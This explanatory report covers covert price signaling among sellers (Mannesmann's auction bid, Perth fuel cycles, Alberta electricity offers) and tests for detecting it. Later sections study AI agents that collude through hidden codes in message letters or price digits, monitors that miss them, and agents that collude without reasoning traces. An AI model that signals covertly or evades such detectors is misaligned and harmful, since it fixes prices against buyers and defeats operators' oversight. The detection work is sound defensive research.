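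Adding 10% to 18.18 gives almost exactly 20. T-Mobil, the only other credible bidder, could therefore take blocks 1 to 5 for the price Mannesmann had offered for the other five. One of T-Mobil's managers said there had been no agreement, but that T-Mobil had "interpreted" Mannesmann's bid "as an offer". T-Mobil bid 20 million on blocks 1 to 5 and did not bid on the others. The auction ended after two rounds, with each company getting half the spectrum at the same low price.

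Requiring coarser bids would not have removed the message in Mannesmann's bid of 18.18 million, even though its digits resemble a code bid. If the rules had allowed only whole millions, Mannesmann could have bid 18 million for the first five blocks, and the next permitted bid would still have been 20 million. The offer got its meaning from the rule that set the next permitted bid, much as code bids got theirs from the FCC's market numbers.

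The two companies could also coordinate easily because each had only one rival and the ten blocks could be split evenly. If T-Mobil did not accept the split, it could expect Mannesmann to bid for blocks 1 to 5 again.

### Programs that raise prices to draw rivals up

Many online sellers use repricing programs, which change a price automatically when a rival changes its own. The simplest kind undercuts the cheapest rival by a small amount, down to a minimum set by the seller. Two such programs can quickly drive a price down to that minimum. A program with a resetting strategy periodically raises its price back to a high level. A rival program that always charges one cent less then raises its price too.

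Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* estimates the effects of both kinds from e-commerce data. Firms that started using repricing tools cut their own prices by 16.93%, and market prices fell by 9.67%. But when a seller with fewer than six serious competitors adopted a resetting strategy, its competitors' prices and market prices both eventually rose by 11.4%. The resulting price cycles were rare, even among products with at least one seller using a repricing tool.

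The rival in this case does not need to recognize the price increase as a message or share a convention with the seller. Hiding reason codes or scrambling the order of entries would have no effect. The seller can keep the cost low by raising its price at night, when few people shop.

### Whether closing the other fields is worthwhile

If sellers can coordinate through prices alone, closing the other fields may deprive buyers of useful information without benefiting them. Perth's retailers had no reason codes or remarks, and bidders in the FCC auction could retaliate without code digits. Some AI sellers have reached high prices without messages, and Miller found that airline fares rose after the settlement that closed most of the side fields.

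The best reason to close side fields anyway is that the gasoline retailers struggled to coordinate without them. BP charged more than its rivals for two days a week over four months, and its first attempt still failed. It needed more than three years to establish two simple rules, a weekday and a 2-cent cut. Melbourne's retailers went through repeated price wars, which benefited buyers. Retailers with an agreed code in a free field could have proposed a weekday in one entry and accepted it in the next, without changing a price.

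A side field also lets sellers say things that are awkward to express in prices. A seller that cuts its price to clear damaged stock cannot use that price to assure rivals that it isn't cheating. A seller that wants to divide customers by type may have to start and end several price cuts before its rivals understand. Byrne and de Roos suggest that firms choose simple pricing rules partly because such rules are easy to test and communicate. The larger groups in the experiment by Harrington and colleagues needed chat even though announcing a price was free.

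Not every seller can afford to propose an increase by raising its own prices first. BP had the most stations, so it could signal with a few while its other stations kept their customers. A small seller with one product would have to risk all of its sales. When every seller has a code that costs no sales to use, any of them can propose an increase.

AI agents may narrow this advantage. The managers in Perth went through about 175 weekly cycles between April 2009 and August 2012. If agents needed as many cycles but each lasted an hour, they would finish in about a week. They could also put an agreed code in the last digits of their prices at little cost, as in the earlier example. But they would still need to agree on or learn that code, which is harder without another field to discuss it in.

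On balance, an operator should close fields that honest buyers hardly use, such as the copier-paper log's optional remark, even if prices can also carry messages. The decision is harder for the reason code, which buyers use to judge sellers. Closing it is likely to help most in a market with many sellers of different sizes and frequently changing conditions, where a price is too crude a message. It would do little in a market with a few sellers and an obvious leader, especially after they have settled on a pattern. In Perth, for example, margins kept growing even after BP gave up its Wednesday signal.

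### Restricting the price itself

An operator could make this signaling more expensive by publishing coarser prices. In the earlier example, A could choose the last whole-dollar digit of a price at a loss of about $5 a week. If the log published prices only in $10 bands, A would have to move its price by up to $50 to choose freely among ten bands. If the loss still grew with the square of the change, it would average about $510 a week. But buyers could no longer see price differences of less than $10, or about 2% of the price of a pallet.

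Publishing rounded prices does little to prevent signaling through large price changes. Fuelwatch could have hidden the 2-cent cuts by rounding the prices it published to the nearest 5 cents, but rivals would still have seen the 11-cent increases on Thursdays. Sellers should also remain free to charge exact prices, because rounding the prices they charge would prevent small price cuts, much as the absence of odd-eighth quotes on Nasdaq did.

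Hiding prices from rivals would weaken signaling and punishment, and it roughly halved the markup in one experiment with AI sellers. The operator could keep prices out of the log and let each buyer ask sellers for private quotes. Klemperer considers a similar change for auctions, in which open bidding ends with a round of sealed bids. A rival could still pose as a buyer or, in some markets, read the price on a sign.

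Private quotes would make it harder for buyers to find the cheapest seller and notice when a seller charges them more than it charges other buyers. Byrne and de Roos estimate that 10% to 15% of Perth's shoppers use the Fuelwatch website on a given day. These shoppers would lose directly if the site closed, and other drivers could lose too if those shoppers keep stations from charging more. Buying agents can compare every price in a log with almost no effort, so they would probably lose more from private quotes than Perth's drivers would from the site closing.

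An operator could instead leave prices public and restrict how sellers set them. Sethi (2026), in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, argues that courts can tell firms to avoid anticompetitive pricing algorithms without controlling prices or suppressing public price information. Klemperer, however, thinks that rules against all signaling through bids in auctions would be cumbersome and not fully effective, and that a better auction design would do more.

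A ban would be easiest to enforce against resetting programs, because the seller explicitly sets the minimum, the maximum and the timing of the jump, and an inspector could ask to see those settings. A language model that generates each price separately may have no such settings.

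## Testing a log for covert signals

Any useful log lets sellers choose some of what they enter, such as prices, so an inspector needs to test whether they are signaling through those choices. The weakest test is whether a seller's choices look unusual. A better test is whether they reveal information that the entries leave out, such as a hidden name or a planned price. The strongest test is whether rivals act on that information.

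### Unusual digits, delays and orders

Suppose an inspector collects 200 of seller A's prices and counts the last digits. If A had no preference, each digit would appear about 20 times. Instead, 7 appears 44 times, and every other digit appears 17 or 18 times. The chi-square statistic measures how far the counts are from the expected ones:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

The digit 7 contributes (44 − 20)² / 20 = 28.8 to the statistic, and the other nine digits together contribute about 3.3, for a total of about 32. With ten digits, the statistic exceeds 16.9 by chance only 5% of the time, and exceeds 32 about once in 5,000 times.

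So A almost certainly favors the digit 7, but many honest sellers favor a digit too. In *Price Points and Price Rigidity*, Levy, Kauffman and Bergen (2008) analyzed more than 100 million price observations and found that 9 was the most common digit in the penny, dime, dollar and ten-dollar places. In Alberta's electricity market, Brown, Eckert and Lin found that Capital Power ended 70% of its offers above $100 in .00, and ENMAX, another large company, ended 62% that way. TransCanada, whose cents followed the daily tagging pattern, used no single ending for more than 4.5% of its offers. A test against an even spread would therefore have given a stronger result for round-number pricing than for TransCanada's pattern. An inspector would have had to count the endings separately for each day of the month to see that a few endings covered most of TransCanada's offers.

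AI sellers may pick some numbers more often than others. Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, studied how language models pick a number between 1 and 30. Two versions of Qwen3 assigned 17 a probability of about 80%, while a third split nearly all of the probability between 15 and 17. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) found that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o-mini both often picked certain numbers, such as 47 and 57. The bias remained even at settings that make a model's choices much more random.

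An inspector should therefore compare A's digits with those A writes in honest use, for example in a practice market where no rival reads the log. The practice instructions need to match the real ones closely, because changing the text before the answer can change the model's preference, as Huang and Liu note.

The test also assumes that the 200 prices are separate choices. If A sets each price once and charges it for ten deliveries, it has made only 20 choices. With the same proportions, the statistic falls to 3.2, which is unremarkable. ATCO's offers in Alberta also repeated prices, and 96% of those ending in .25 were at either $992.25 or $994.25.

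Delays and the order of entries also need to be compared with honest use. Software that posts each entry as soon as it is ready might produce delays clustered around two seconds. A second cluster around eight seconds would need an explanation, but the cause might just be retries after failed connections. Honest software also usually lists entries in a consistent order, such as by delivery time, so it would be more suspicious if A used all 120 possible orders of five entries equally often than if it strongly preferred one.

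#### Testing many fields at once

An inspector who tests ten fields for each of three sellers runs 30 tests. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. The inspector can correct for this simply by dividing the 5% by the number of tests. For 30 tests of ten digits each, this raises the threshold from 16.9 to about 26.5, which A's result of 32 still exceeds. If the inspector tests each of ten months separately, there are 300 tests and the threshold is about 32.4, so A's result falls below it.

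The correction works only if the inspector knows how many tests there were. An inspector who scrolls through a log until something looks odd has in effect run an unknown number of tests. They can fix this by describing the pattern exactly and then checking for it in entries that nobody has examined yet.

A seller can signal and still pass this test if it uses "weather" and "carrier delay" in the same proportions as honest sellers. Testing sellers one at a time can also miss coordination that appears only when the inspector compares them. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* that, for one profitable kind of coordination among bidders, testing each bidder separately catches colluders no more often than it falsely accuses honest bidders.

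### Predicting hidden facts from free choices

A covert signal must be related to something its readers want to know, such as who wrote an anonymous entry or what the writer will charge next week. An inspector can train a program to guess that fact from the log and see which fields improve its guesses.

Brown, Cajueiro and colleagues (2023), in *Information and Transparency*, tested whether a large company, such as ATCO, could identify its rivals from Alberta's anonymous electricity offers. They trained a program to label each rival offer as Capital Power's, TransCanada's or another company's. The market operator published the names after 60 days, so the program could learn only from older data. To label the offers from May 2013, for instance, they trained it on offers from December 2012 to February 2013.

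The program was a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on the answer. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an offer. In one example for May 2013, TransCanada had made 22% of the 51,349 offers that ATCO's program had to label. The tree excluded offers larger than 66.5 megawatt-hours, then kept only those whose prices had cents from 6 to 84 and shared those cents with other offers in the same hour. TransCanada had made 49% of the offers that remained, so the tests roughly matched its pattern, although no one had described that pattern to the program.

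Before Alberta's market monitor published its accusation in August 2013, the programs labeled 86% of offers correctly on average, but in May 2013 a program that always answered "somebody else" would have been right 63% of the time. The results for TransCanada are more informative. From May to July, when ATCO's program attributed an offer to TransCanada, it was right 88% of the time on average. In September it was right less than half the time, because TransCanada had switched to cents that looked random. By November its accuracy was recovering, as offers made after the switch entered its training data.

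To see which details mattered, the researchers shuffled one variable at a time and measured how much accuracy fell. These are the drops for ATCO's program, in percentage points:

| Variable | May to July | August to December |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity offered | 11.8 | 9.5 |
| Whole-dollar part of the price | 10.6 | 11.9 |
| Cents | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| How often the same cents appeared that hour | 3.5 | −0.2 |

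Quantity and whole dollars depend on the size of a plant and what its owner wants to earn, but the cents and their frequency have no obvious business reason if nobody is signaling. The frequency stopped helping the program after the accusation, which is consistent with the end of TransCanada's pattern. The cents still helped, however, and most of the program's success came from details that a company could hardly avoid revealing.

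Prediction shows that a field carries information rivals could use, but not that the writer put it there on purpose or that anyone read it.

#### A shuffle test for reason codes

An inspector of the copier-paper log can run a simpler version of this test. Suppose A logged 60 late deliveries for which codes 4 and 7 were both true, and used each code 30 times. A raised its price within a week after 18 of the code 7 entries and 6 of the code 4 entries. The inspector shuffles the codes among the 60 entries many times and counts how often at least 18 code 7 entries are followed by a price increase. That happens in about two shuffles out of 1,000, so the link between code 7 and price increases is probably not a coincidence.

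A link between A's codes and its prices may still have an innocent explanation. A might write "carrier delay" when its carrier is overloaded, and raise its prices because an overloaded carrier charges more. To allow for this, the inspector can shuffle codes only among weeks when the carrier charged about the same.

Similar sellers can make similar choices without communicating. In an experiment by Xu and colleagues, language models bid in simulated auctions. After the researchers controlled for everything an auditor could see, the bids of two agents built on the same model were still slightly correlated (0.053, where 1 is a perfect correlation). For agents built on different models, the correlation was practically zero.

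Real markets can contain much stronger innocent correlations. Xu and colleagues also examined 77,684 bids from 39 bidders in auctions for the right to assemble blocks on Ethereum. The bids of some pairs moved together so closely that a test would need a threshold between 0.50 and 0.81 to flag only 5% of the pairs the researchers treated as honest. Collecting more data would not lower the threshold, because the correlations were real. For example, one company may lawfully bid under several names. An inspector should find out which agents share an owner or a model before treating a correlation as suspicious.

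### Whether rivals react

A signal can affect prices only if somebody acts on it. Brown, Eckert and Lin looked for such reactions in Alberta from November 2011 to June 2013. They measured late changes in how much power each company offered above $100, excluding changes planned the day before. They looked for a reaction after four hours, the soonest a company relying on the hourly list could react.

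Two of the three companies reacted to their rivals late enough to have used the list. Four hours after a large change by its rivals, ATCO was 2.5 percentage points more likely to make a change, compared with an average of 12.1% per hour. Capital Power was 2.2 points more likely, compared with an average of 6.2%. TransCanada reacted after three hours, which was too soon to have used the list but consistent with using other public data.

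The evidence that companies reacted to particular rivals is weaker. Capital Power was 3.1 points more likely to change its offers four hours after a large change by ATCO, and none of the three companies clearly reacted at that delay to changes that involved only smaller or less active rivals. But tests of whether each company treated its rivals differently overall gave p-values of 0.05 for ATCO, 0.33 for Capital Power and 0.91 for TransCanada. Only ATCO's result reached the usual 5% standard, meaning that differences at least that large would appear about 5% of the time if ATCO treated all its rivals alike.

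The results for Capital Power's one-dollar price steps are also mixed. ATCO and TransCanada were no more likely to change their offers after hours in which Capital Power had used the pattern. When TransCanada did raise offers after such hours, it priced them $29.75 lower on average. It may have been competing harder or pricing just below a block it expected to stay expensive. ATCO responded to how much power Capital Power offered, but only when the pattern was present, which suggests the pattern helped ATCO recognize Capital Power.

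These estimates all come from watching the market. The researchers could not see exactly when in the last day a company changed its offers, and both companies in a pair may have been reacting to the same news. To rule out shared news as the cause, a tester has to alter the suspected signal and see whether the reaction changes.

### A partner and an outsider

*Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested this approach on AI agents in simulated markets, each with three sellers and three buyers. Each seller could send the other sellers one message an hour. In some markets, two sellers shared a code in which the first letter of one seller's message signaled whether the other should keep or lower its price.

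The test works on saved records:

1. Take the exact instructions and history that the partner received in some hour.
2. Reword the other seller's message without changing its meaning.
3. Run the partner several times on the original message and several times on the reworded one, and compare its prices.
4. Do the same with an outsider, a fresh copy of the same model that gets the public history but not the partner's private instructions, memory or notes.
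5. Subtract the outsider's change in behavior from the partner's.

The measure of change runs from 0 to 1. If a partner can only lower its price or keep it, and it lowers the price 90% of the time after the original message and 30% of the time after the reworded one, the change is 0.6. Denamganaï also subtracts the change that appears when an agent answers the same message twice, so that erratic behavior is not mistaken for collusion.

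Each row of the table shows the gap between partner and outsider, based on 40 replayed hours. The last column shows how many of ten markets a language model flagged as collusive after reading all the sellers' messages.

| Market | Gap (95% interval) | Flagged by the reader |
|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.04) | 9 |
| Shared profit, neutral messages | −0.01 (−0.13 to 0.10) | 10 |
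| Shared profit, plan stated openly | −0.10 (−0.22 to 0.00) | 10 |
| Shared profit and code | 0.59 (0.41 to 0.75) | 6 |
| Code, with a stated plan that agreed | 0.48 (0.32 to 0.64) | 9 |
| Code, with a stated plan that disagreed | 0.53 (0.30 to 0.74) | 9 |

The last two rows come from different hours of the same ten markets. The gap was large whenever the sellers had a code and close to zero when they did not. Having a language model read the messages did not show which sellers had a code. The model flagged nine of the ten honest markets, because ordinary sellers talked openly about minimum prices. When it read only the messages of the seller that might be sending the code, it flagged none of the 50 markets.

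The result is encouraging for tests of this kind, but the task was easy. Denamganaï gave the agents their code, wrote the sender's messages from a script, and used one model and one market. The colluders did not know about the test or try to avoid it. If agents learned a code that became part of the model itself, the outsider might understand it too, which would shrink the gap. The test also cannot detect sellers that collude through a shared profit motive without a code.

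Another blind spot is that rewording a message removes a code carried by its form but not one carried by its meaning. An inspector can safely rewrite a price of 412.60 as 412.6, but "weather" and "carrier delay" mean different things to an honest reader. If the inspector swaps one for the other, an outsider may react too, and an innocent partner may react more strongly than the outsider because it uses the same carrier.

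The replay also requires the partner's private instructions and history. A company can test its own agents this way, but the operator of a log shared by many companies usually cannot.

### Running a response test on a live log

An operator can still control what each reader sees. In a response test, it alters or removes a suspected signal and checks whether rivals behave differently. For the reason codes in the copier-paper log, it could proceed as follows:

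1. Choose the late deliveries for which codes 4 and 7 are both true. The standardized version of such an entry lists both codes.
2. Each day, choose at random which sellers see the standardized version. The others see the code that A posted.
3. Record each rival's price the next day.
4. Compare how rivals responded to A's choice of code when they could see it and when they could not.

Suppose seller B resets its price daily and A has one such delivery a day for 200 days. These are the days on which B then raised its price:

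| What B saw | A had posted code 7 | A had posted code 4 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's code | 20 of 50 days | 5 of 50 days | 30 points |
| Both codes | 11 of 50 days | 9 of 50 days | 4 points |

B reacted to the choice of code mainly when it could see that choice. The two differences are 26 points apart, and a gap that large in either direction would arise by chance about 2% of the time. The second row makes this better evidence than the shuffle test. If an overloaded carrier had led A to post code 7 and had raised B's costs, B would also have raised its prices on the days when it saw both codes.

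B might still have an honest reason to react to the words "carrier delay", because it may expect the same carrier to delay its shipments too. The operator can check whether sellers that joined the log recently and have no history with A react similarly. A test of the cents is easier to interpret, because it is hard to find a business reason for B to behave differently when the log shows $412.17 instead of $412.

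The standardized version must be true, so that it costs honest readers some detail but does not mislead them. It also needs the operator's signature in place of A's. The log's rules should state that the operator may standardize fields without notice, so that sellers accept the practice when they join.

Sellers can spoil the test by sharing what they see. If C passes the original entry to B, B will react on days when the operator thinks B saw nothing. The operator could instead choose days at random and standardize the field for every seller on those days, while buyers still see the original. A seller that also has a buyer's account could still see the original.

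A negative result is weak evidence if the signal is rare. If A uses its code only twice a year, 200 days of testing may include one signal or none. The sellers may also be using another field, or a code for raising prices next month, when the operator is no longer looking for a reaction. The operator would need about four times as many days to detect a reaction half as strong as B's with the same confidence.

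### Detection across organizations

Some researchers try to detect collusion with probes, which are programs that read a model's internal activity. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) found that probes often succeed by recognizing which agents were told to collude. When agents with the same instructions could choose whether to collude, a probe caught only 45% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) concluded that a single check is not enough at such low false-alarm rates, and that inspectors should accumulate evidence over many interactions.

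These methods need access to the model, which one company will rarely give another. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a detector that needs only messages, tool calls and their timing. It combines several tests, including shuffle tests and measures of how regular the gaps between messages are. Its alarm threshold is set using periods known to be honest. For a 1% false-alarm rate, only one in a hundred of those periods may score above the threshold. The tables in the August 2026 version give detection and error rates, but Ghanem labels every figure an illustrative placeholder, so nobody yet knows how well the detector works.

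Ghanem's mathematical limit does not depend on those figures. For any test that only reads the record:

detection rate ≤ α + √(ε / 2)

Here α is the false-alarm rate, and ε measures in nats how much the signaling record differs statistically from an honest one. In the earlier digit example, suppose honest digits are evenly spread and a signaling seller uses 7 for 22% of its prices. Then ε is about 0.05 for a single price, so a test with a 1% false-alarm rate can catch the seller from one price at most 17% of the time. If the prices are independent, the ε values of 200 prices add up to about 10, and the formula no longer limits detection.

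A seller that signals rarely adds very little to ε. If ε totals 0.005 over the whole record, a test with a 1% false-alarm rate can catch the seller at most 6% of the time. This limit applies to inspectors who only watch. Ghanem suggests that an inspector who interferes with the traffic, as an operator does in a response test, might do better.

### What a positive result justifies

Competition authorities also search price data for signs of cartels. The OECD background note *Data Screening Tools in Competition Investigations* (2022) says that such searches are rarely enough to prove a violation. Authorities mostly use them to decide whether to open an investigation or which cases to pursue first. Many keep their methods secret because companies that know what an authority looks for may change their behavior, as TransCanada did in 2013.

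Even a fairly accurate test can flag more honest sellers than dishonest ones. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 sellers are signaling, and that a test catches 45% of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. It will flag four or five signaling sellers and about ten honest ones, so an operator that expelled everyone flagged would mostly expel innocent sellers.

Closing a field needs much less proof, because a mistake does less harm and doesn't single anyone out. Suppose losing the optional remark would cost buyers $100 a week in convenience, and signaling through it would cost them $2,000 a week. If closing the field would end the signaling loss, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of signaling is above 5%. Alberta's regulator likewise ended the hourly list without finding a specific case of coordination.

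The right response depends on both the evidence and the cost of being wrong:

| Evidence | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| Unusual digits, delays or orders | Repeat the test on new entries |
| Free choices that predict a hidden fact | Close the field if honest readers hardly need it |
| Rivals that react only when they can see the choice | Close or standardize the field, and ask the agents' owners for their records |
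| Instructions, notes or messages that explain the code | Penalize the owner, if the log's rules prohibited the signal |

Anyone accusing an agent's owner also has to show what the owner did or knew. A response test may show that B's agent acts on A's reason codes, but the agents may have learned the code without either company noticing. The owner's instructions to its agent and the agent's saved notes are better evidence on that point. In Denamganaï's experiment, the partner's notes mentioned the code in all 40 hours sampled from markets that had a code but no stated plan.

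Agents may not always leave such a record. In a separate experiment that Rose and colleagues examined, agents judged one another's work, and at least one agent colluded in 229 of 480 rounds. In only two of those 229 rounds did another language model find reasoning about collusion in the agents' written explanations. The researchers could not tell whether the agents in the other rounds had colluded deliberately or judged badly. An operator with evidence like that could reasonably change the log but would have little basis for punishing the agents' owners.
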